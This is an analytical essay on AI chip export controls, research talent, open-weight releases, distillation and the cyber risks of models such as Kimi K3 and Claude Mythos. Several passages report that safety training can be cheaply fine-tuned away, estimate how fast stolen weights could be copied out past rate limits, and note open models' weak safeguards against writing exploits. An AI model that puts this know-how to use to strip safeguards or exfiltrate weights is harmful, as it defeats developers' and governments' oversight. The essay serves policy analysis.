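The best evidence that the controls held comes from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power. Companies that want looser controls have a reason to complain about them, but DeepSeek's statement about V3.2 is more convincing because the company was explaining a weakness in its own product.

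The supply figures fit these accounts. ChinaTalk's central estimate gives China about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading designers had sold. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is about the same as Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips in China at the end of 2025.

China's own chip production hasn't filled the gap left by the controls. Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* judged this not enough for frontier training, because many developers shared the supply and the chips had a high defect rate. Chinese companies also kept spending money and taking legal risks to get Nvidia chips, which they would have had little reason to do if Huawei's had been good enough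 and plentiful.

The best evidence on the other side is the output of Chinese developers. In the Epoch AI data that Akimitsu uses, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025 and American ones released 68. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to many models. Neither figure measures who has the most capable model, and OpenRouter is only one platform, but Chinese developers would probably not be doing this well if the controls had crippled them.

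Chinese models have also lagged the best American ones by only about seven months on average, by Epoch AI's measure. Chatham House points to weak enforcement, a growing grey market and better algorithms, and argues that people will get around any single point of control. It also cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which appeared in 2023 despite American export controls. On this view, the controls mainly gave Chinese companies a reason to economise and to buy domestic chips.

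The cases for and against the controls are partly about different outcomes. Much of the evidence for the controls concerns the frontier, where developers need more chips each year. The evidence against them mostly concerns capabilities that American companies had reached a few months earlier, which take fewer chips to match as time passes. The stock-and-flow example predicts this pattern. It also predicts that the lag would grow if the controls were tight, so a lag of only seven months suggests that they weren't, or that algorithms and distillation made up for much of the shortage.

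Nobody knows how long China's lag would have been without controls, and China has never faced tight ones. Over four years, the US allowed sales of slightly weaker chips, left remote access open, suspended or withdrew several rules, and began to license sales of the H200. The record is therefore poor evidence of what strict and steady controls would do.

The end of the 90-day period in February 2027 may provide a better test. If Chinese developers lose much of their rented computing within a few weeks, and those that relied on it most then fall further behind than those with their own chips, the loss would most likely be the cause. If both groups keep pace with American companies for another year or two, it will be harder to argue that the controls limit what China can develop.

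## Is specialist talent necessary, and can it be withheld?

*The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that AI systems are only as strong as their weakest input, so a country with chips, electricity and data but no talent would have nobody to build anything. This treats talent like the bicycle frame in the earlier example, which no number of spare wheels can replace. Whether that is right depends on what "talent" means.

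### Headcount, top researchers and know-how

| Meaning of "talent" | Possible measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Technical staff when the project starts | Companies count staff differently |
| A few top researchers | Members with papers at leading conferences before the project starts | Misses people who don't publish |
| Unwritten know-how | Members who have already trained a large model | Hard to observe from outside |

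Epoch AI warns that its staff figures aren't comparable across companies, even though headcount looks like the easiest thing to measure. For Google it counts only the main AI division, while its total for OpenAI includes many people in support roles. A total also doesn't show the mix of jobs, and a project needs both people with research ideas and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together.

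Analysts often identify top researchers by papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) separates these "top-tier" researchers from an elite of about 2%. Citation counts are riskier because they can rise as a result of the outcome being studied. The Hoover Institution (2026) found that the median citation count of DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 to 681 in about a year, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's 2025 papers. Using the later figure would overstate how distinguished the team was when it built the R1 model.

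Know-how includes being able to tell whether a training run failed because of a bug or a bad idea. An opinion piece in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, calls this "the tacit art of doing research". The talent claim stated earlier refers to this kind of know-how, since it requires at least one member who has trained a large model before.

### Where leading researchers train and work

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports figures from *The Economist* for the 2025 conference. The methods may differ, so small differences between the two years are weak evidence of a real change.

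| Share of NeurIPS researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began their studies or careers in China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | About 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | – |

Many researchers trained in China used to leave. By 2025, nearly 70% of those with a first degree from China were working there, more than double the 2019 share. The pattern extends beyond NeurIPS. At a global AI conference covered in The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half of the papers, and the United States for about 32%.

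The United States still has many AI researchers, but its net inflow has fallen. The *2026 AI Index report*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the country. Its measure of net inflow, a 12-month average, fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The data leave out talent in China, so they can't show how many people moved there instead.

In an NCA that compares countries, these figures suggest that talent can't explain much of the difference between the two leaders. Both have thousands of capable researchers, so neither is a case of low talent. A useful test would have to compare projects, including some with very few experienced people.

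### The people behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek comes closest to such a test. According to Stanford HAI (2026), its R1 model briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. The Hoover Institution counted 223 authors on DeepSeek's first five papers. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time staff later that year. The comparison is rough because author lists omit support staff, but a developer evidently didn't need thousands of researchers to match the frontier.

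By April 2026 DeepSeek had published seven main papers with 356 authors, but only a core of 31 people had worked on all seven. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations the Hoover researchers could find, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, including ten of the core 31. Another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and they were the most cited, with an average of 4,108 citations.

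Most members of DeepSeek's team didn't need American training, but the team included people with American experience. The study can't show whether DeepSeek would have succeeded without them.

The Hoover researchers also found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and they treat this as evidence that the United States fails to retain the people it trains. Sheehan and Zhuang found that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later and only ten had left for Chinese ones. The two results are compatible because the Hoover sample contains only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers, which researchers who stayed in the United States were unlikely to have done. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is therefore the better guide to how many people return.

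Ten returnees can still matter a lot. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

Departures from DeepSeek give some evidence on whether particular people are necessary. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* reports that 25 of 391 authors had left, as had two of the 15 who appeared most often on DeepSeek's early model papers. Guo Daya, a key contributor to R1, left for ByteDance. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cites a report that Guo's pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year.

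DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 anyway. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* notes that ten of the model's nearly 300 contributors had already left. Anyone who left before the work began can't have been necessary for V4, but some of the ten may have finished their part before leaving. The high pay isn't evidence of necessity either, because it shows only that employers expect a researcher like Guo to contribute a lot, which is the kind of effect that regression measures.

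### Has a team of newcomers reached the frontier?

No clear case seems to be public. Many new developers start with people from older ones. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and two former DeepMind scientists founded Reflection AI, which had about 320 staff, according to FutureSearch. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist.

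DeepSeek looks like the best candidate for a counterexample, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, came from finance. But LabIndex, an online directory and a fairly weak source, lists a core researcher who had spent two years at Tencent's WeChat AI group. Whether that group counts as an established laboratory depends on the definition, and an analyst who counts only the leading American companies might well classify DeepSeek as a team of newcomers.

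DeepSeek also gained experience by training DeepSeek LLM, V2 and V3 before R1, so the R1 project did have members who had trained a large model. This is consistent with talent being necessary, but it makes talent less useful as a chokepoint, because a company with chips, money and a few years can produce its own experienced staff.

R1 matched a capability level that others had already reached. The claim that a developer needs experienced people to reach a level *first* has not been refuted so far, though perhaps only because every serious contender has had some.

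### Could more chips make up for missing researchers?

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is symmetric, so if extra researchers can make up for missing chips, the reverse is also true. If neither can replace the other, both are necessary.

As described earlier, Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity from 27 company-years and got 2.58 with one specification and about zero with the other. Their first regression is

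ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is the computing power used for research, H is staff, w is the wage and r is the price of computing. The estimated σ is high because companies moved strongly towards computing as it became cheaper.

The second specification, which counts near-frontier experiments instead of computing power, adds training compute, T, to the regression:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

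These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, but companies kept paying for them, which suggests that researchers can't replace experiments.

The assumption that K is always one third of T undermines this second estimate. Because T is already in the regression, K adds no information. The estimate of σ therefore depends only on how staff numbers moved with relative prices when training compute is held fixed, and it could be near zero regardless of what companies actually spent on experiments.

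The one-third figure is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate by Josh You that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. If the ratio was constant, the error wouldn't bias the results, but nobody knows whether it was.

The high estimate isn't safe to extrapolate either. In the standard formula with equal weights, an elasticity of 2.58 implies that a company with no researchers could match a balanced one by using about three times as much computing. That was absurd before AI systems could do research, and no company in the data came close to having no researchers.

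*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the findings inconclusive and proposes randomly assigning teams different amounts of staff and computing. A cheaper alternative would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but they would directly compare the value of more staff with that of more computing.

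### Could AI do the research?

Whitfill and Wu's model also allows for AI that can do everything a human researcher does. Total research labour is then

L = H + AK′/c

where K′ is the computing power available for running AI researchers, A is algorithmic efficiency and c is the computing needed for one AI researcher before efficiency gains. With invented numbers, if one AI researcher runs on four chips, a laboratory that loses 200 people can replace them with 800 chips. Human talent is then no longer necessary, provided that the laboratory has the chips and a model good enough to run on them.

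*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how close AI has come to this in one part of research: choosing experiments and interpreting the results. It set eight problems, such as selecting training data. The model being tested only described experiments, and a separate AI agent coded and ran them. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four experts worked with the same agent under the same limits, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best expert attempt at each problem was the point of comparison.

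The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as that expert standard, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It needed roughly 17 hours on the chip to get as far as an expert did in 40. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Frontier models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

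The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The problems were also tidier than most frontier research, since each fitted on one chip and came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems, and the model was at a disadvantage because the experts had the score available.

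None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a structural component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this is weaker evidence that people are necessary than it seems. The experts did have one clear advantage in judgement. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas another leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment.

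TasteVal is a good counterexample to the claim that human experts are necessary for designing experiments on small, well-defined problems. It doesn't test whether AI can choose which problems to work on. Tadepalli models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. A shortage of people for those tasks can delay the whole process, however many AI researchers a company runs. In that model, the share of human-only tasks shrinks as AI improves, so the number of people required could fall from 300 to 30 before reaching zero.

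*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a calculation suggesting that AI progress still depended on growth in other inputs, including staff. A self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity over a period in which its models rose 16 points, or 9% per point. The paper treats the fourfold figure as too high but also suggests that the gain per point is rising. Leading companies still increased their staff two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, which would be odd if AI had already made researchers dispensable.

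As AI takes over more of the work, the condition to test changes from "experienced people" to "experienced people, or a strong enough model and the chips to run it". A chokepoint in talent would partly become a chokepoint in computing power and model access. A company that keeps its best model on its own servers can refuse access or limit what the model does. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, for instance, refused one of TasteVal's eight problems.

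### Who could withhold a researcher?

Specialist talent can't be withheld the way a company can decline to sell a chip, because researchers decide where to work. Governments can only make some of those choices harder.

Since 2018, the United States has discouraged Chinese researchers from coming or staying, through actual and proposed limits on student visas and long delays in renewals. Sheehan and Zhuang also describe border officials searching researchers' devices, and high-profile indictments that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the government had racially profiled them. Most Chinese researchers already in the country stayed, but more of the next generation never came. China's universities and companies improved over the same years, so visa policy can't explain the whole change. Still, if visa policy affected China's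 supply of talent, it probably increased it.

The main practical difference between export controls and visa limits is that an export control keeps chips out of China, at least until someone smuggles them in, while a Chinese student refused a US visa is already there. Visa limits can withhold only what the student would have learned abroad, and the 145 DeepSeek authors with purely Chinese careers suggest that learning abroad matters less than it used to. *The Weakest Link* instead recommends easier visas and case-by-case vetting of Chinese scientists.

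A government can also try to keep its own people at home. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. That might protect some secrets, but researchers who can't travel learn less from others. A general ban on leaving the country or changing jobs would violate basic freedoms and punish people for what they know rather than for anything they have done.

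Employers have milder ways to keep talent from rivals. FutureSearch mentions non-compete periods of 6 to 12 months, during which a departing researcher can't join a rival. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones on average, so a year's wait could make some of that researcher's knowledge out of date. Companies can also pay people to stay. Fortune (2026) and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* both report that DeepSeek sought outside money partly to do this.

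None of this stops knowledge from spreading in print. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan gave the example of Z.ai adopting a method from its rival DeepSeek that makes models cheaper to run. Z.ai didn't have to hire the people who invented it. Unwritten know-how spreads less easily, but when an experienced researcher changes employer, the old team usually keeps most of what it knew and the new one gains it too. Export controls on chips don't face this difficulty, because moving a chip leaves the previous owner without it.

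Researchers can also withhold their own work, which doesn't restrict anyone's freedom of movement. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies. Such departures would prevent a capability only if too few experienced people stayed to build it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 500 people who have trained large models and needs 50 of them for its next one. If 200 leave, the company still has six times as many as it needs. The departures might slow the company down or draw public attention to the danger. But the staff most worried about safety would be the ones who left, and colleagues who worried less would build the next model.

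## What stays necessary once model weights are published, copied or stolen?

A company that loses its chips or its researchers may be unable to build its next model. Neither loss matters to somebody who can download a finished one. To use a capability, a person needs enough inference compute, plus either a copy of the model's weights or access to a service that runs them:

use if and only if inference compute and (weights or hosted access)

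The weights can come from that person's own training run or from somebody else's:

weights if and only if (training compute and talent and data) or a copy

Training compute and talent may be necessary for the first developer of a model, because no copy exists yet. For everyone afterwards, they are only INUS conditions, needed for one of several routes to obtaining the model.

The table below sorts people by whether they have a large training cluster and whether they can use a capability that nobody else can cut off. Customers of a hosted service do not meet the second condition, because the provider can end their access.

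| | No large training cluster | Large training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Can use the capability | Before release: nobody. After release: anyone with the weights and enough chips to run them | The developer |
| Cannot use it | Most people | Developers whose models fell short |

The upper-left cell is the corner that stays empty while the developer keeps the weights private, which makes training compute look necessary. Publishing the weights fills that cell. In the example of seven invented developers, suppose someone with no more than 10²³ FLOP of their own downloads E's model, which scored 95. If the outcome is using the capability, that one user reduces the effect size from 0.57 to 0.

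Having the weights is still necessary for this kind of use, but withholding them gets harder as more developers reach the capability, because every holder has to refuse to share its weights and keep thieves out. If ten holders each had an independent 10% chance per year (an invented figure) of publishing their weights or having them stolen, the chance of this happening to at least one of them within a year would be about 65%.

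### How long does the corner stay empty?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long the major open-weight releases since May 2024 lagged behind closed models. For each release, he counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

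Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on that index, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Earlier lags were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so there is no obvious trend.

The lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

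Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other measurements, made with different tests, that give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates public tests from private ones whose questions developers can't see.

| Measurement | Type of test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 |
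| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that some open-weight developers have, deliberately or not, trained for the public ones. If so, the shorter lag estimates overstate what these models can do, and with it the risk of misuse.

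A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in capability. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts this as 3.4 months behind because GPT-5.4 had reached that level in March. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

Researchers also disagree about how useful open-weight models are in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the same coding tasks as the leading closed models. However, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks.

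### What does it take to run the strongest one?

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that they take up about 5.6 terabytes at the usual precision, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits each. Even the compressed version is far too large for a gaming PC.

An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them could barely hold the compressed weights. A realistic setup would use two standard servers with eight chips each. Renting those 16 chips would cost about $1,150 a day, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour.

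The chips needn't all come from Nvidia. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that Moonshot tested the previous version, Kimi K3, on H200s and on other suppliers' processors.

People with less hardware have to wait longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, a capability that a group can run on two rented servers a few months after it first appears in frontier models will reach home computers some months later.

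Running costs are low too. At the prices AISI used, one attempt at its simulated network attack using the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far into the attack, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Opus.

### Dangerous capabilities and safeguards

In July 2026, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks, according to TechInformed.

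The test included 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never achieved "arbitrary code execution" (making the program run any code the attacker chooses), while the strongest closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

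CAISI had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2. Its safeguards let it help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on the American models CAISI compared it with. But it appeared harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

Better safeguards might not help for long, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of an open-weight model, Llama 2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack on the closed model took as few as ten examples and cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's customisation service. OpenAI can screen what customers submit to that service, or shut it down, but a developer has no such control over a copy on somebody else's computer.

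Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber capabilities before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A model that lacks a skill is safer than one trained not to use it, provided that nobody can easily teach the skill back. It isn't clear how much training that would take. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the technological readiness of models that resist such retraining as "low", meaning that no working prototype existed.

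### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation requires access to the service, a model to start from and some training compute, but not the original weights. It produces a new model that may have only part of the original's capabilities.

American companies say that Chinese rivals have distilled their models on a large scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

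DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation in September 2025, in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature*. It said it hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that its data came from the web and might contain text generated by OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't easily check either company's claim, because the companies hold the account records and the training data.

Even if the accusations are true, they don't show how much of a Chinese model's capability came from distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. One plausible mechanism is that closed models usually refuse to write exploits for the public, so a developer copying their answers collects few examples. If that is right, refusals keep the skill from rivals who train on the answers, as well as from the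 customers who ask.

### Stealing the weights

A thief gets the whole model without training anything. The stolen copy also lacks the monitoring and account bans that protect the hosted version.

Model weights are small enough to move over an ordinary connection. Barnett puts the weights of the top open-weight models at around one terabyte. If a closed model is about the same size, copying it takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second.

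A company can limit how fast data leaves its servers. At ten megabits per second, stealing a one-terabyte file of weights would take about nine days, which gives the security team a better chance of noticing. Compression weakens this defence, since a thief who shrinks the file to a tenth of its size needs less than a day.

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of weight security as "medium", meaning that it still needed significant effort to work in practice. Securing weights is hard partly because the company has to keep using them. It runs them all day to answer customers' questions, on many chips at once, in data centres where many people work. Insiders are a risk as well as outside hackers.

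No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have been publicly reported. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret and not share the weights. In that case, theft would add one user to the corner, whereas publication adds anyone who can afford the chips.

### Why nobody can take a release back

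When a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can block some requests, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI notes that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are published. It can delete its own download page but not the copies on other people's computers.

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett argues that the difficulty begins before release. Suppose two rival governments agree to destroy a dangerous model. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and anyone with access could have kept one. Each government could delete everything it had and still be unable to prove it to the other. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

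Sharing the weights with a small group is a little safer than publishing them, because the authorities might catch a leak before it spreads. But they would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them on a public forum about a week later.

Barnett therefore rates the development and release of catastrophically dangerous models as "almost impossible" to reverse, but losing track of AI chips as only "difficult". A government could in principle search for hidden chips, but after a release it would have to monitor every cluster able to run the model. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a cluster of about 16 chips is enough, which is far below the threshold of the American remote-access rule of November 2026, the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

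An irreversible release doesn't always cause permanent danger. A model that can exploit today's software becomes less useful to criminals as companies fix the flaws it can find. Help with a biological weapon would probably stay useful for longer, because people can't strengthen human immunity as quickly as they can fix software.

### The case for publishing anyway

Open weights have large benefits. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and rely on it not to change or disappear. AISI uses them for safety research that requires access to the weights.

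Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a broader case in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in April 2026. Most countries can't train an advanced model. In a 2024 count he cites, China and the United States had 49 cloud regions with AI chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Without open weights, many countries would have to send their data to a foreign provider. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers beyond the reach of Western regulators.

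Some of his evidence for this displacement is weak. In one survey, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. That shows employees ignoring their employers' rules about chatbots, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if developers stopped publishing dangerous models.

His alternative is to leave the weights open and put the controls in the chips. A tamper-resistant module would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations and report regularly to a licensing authority. A chip that failed to report would lose some of its functions.

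Chips already in use don't have such modules. Gomes accepts this and compares the transition to the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, when governments tightened the rules for new production but tolerated old equipment for years. The comparison works for harms that depend on how much old equipment remains in use, since each scrapped refrigerator helps the ozone layer a little. But a group that wants to misuse a downloaded model needs perhaps 16 chips, and the leading American designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. His plan could make large-scale training and use easier to monitor long before it had any effect on such a group.

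The two sides also disagree about who gains more from an open cyber tool. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Delangue says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, replies that a hospital can't change its defences in a week, as a ransomware gang can change its tactics.

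Most of the benefits of publishing weights don't depend on including a model's most dangerous skills, so a developer could remove or withhold those and publish the rest, as Moonshot tried to do. Getting every developer to do this is harder. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American restriction wouldn't bind the companies that make them.

### What can anyone still withhold?

Inference compute is still necessary after release, but the amount depends on the plan. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, so 100 million tokens, enough for one long attempt at a network attack, take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip assumed earlier, 16 chips would finish in about an hour. A million such attempts in a month would take about 20,000 chips. (Models usually generate text less efficiently than this, so the real numbers could be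 several times higher.)

Controls on inference can limit mass use, such as attacking every company in a country at once, much better than they can limit a single careful attack, because a government is far more likely to notice 20,000 chips than 16.

Scarce computing power also limits legitimate providers. In July 2026, three days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing power. Moonshot published the weights a week later, and its shortage didn't stop anyone with their own chips from running them.

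An attacker needs some inputs whichever model they use. A biological weapon, for example, requires biological material and equipment, which can't be downloaded. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, but this is a chokepoint only if the attacker has no other source, such as a natural sample. Publishing a model's weights doesn't weaken screening directly, though it may do so indirectly if the model helps the attacker find a supplier that doesn't screen.

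A cyberattack requires hardly any special materials, but it does need a flaw in the target's software or a person to deceive. The flaw is a necessary condition that the intended victim can remove by fixing the software.

Hosted access remains a chokepoint for any capability that only closed models have, until someone publishes a model with the same capability.

### What was the delay worth in the case of Mythos?

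In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. It was less clear whether the model had made a practical difference to finding them.

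Judging by Epoch AI's cyber index, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had at least six months before anyone could download an equivalent. In October, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview, according to Mantell and Stewart, who warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. In July, Kimi K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 browser tasks. These results don't support the view that restricting access was pointless, at least for the most advanced skills. Uren (2026) had argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had already closed the gap.

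How much they could do in that time depends on how quickly they fix flaws. Suppose an organisation fixes a constant share of its remaining flaws each month.

| Share fixed each month | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% |

In six months, the faster organisation removes most of the flaws and the slower one removes about a quarter. A large software company with access to Mythos Preview might resemble the faster one. Papadatos's hospital is probably closer to the slower one. It wouldn't have had Mythos Preview, so it would have to wait for its suppliers to send fixes and then install them.

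Publishing a fix for open-source software can also reveal the flaw to attackers before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The model was months behind the frontier, but it could do this because the fixes showed where the flaws were, and locating them is the hard part. Keeping the best model private therefore doesn't protect users between a fix's publication and its delivery, but shortening that time would.

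Some people called the wave of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026 "Black October". Lambert (2026), who is usually sympathetic to open models, describes it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. His best guess is that more people and resources were also going into repairs. We can't tell from the number of disclosures whether the delay worked, because the number rises both when attackers find more flaws and when defenders find them first.

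The same six months would help much less against a biological threat. Software companies can write and distribute a fix in days, but developing a vaccine and producing enough of it usually takes far longer than the current lag of open-weight models.
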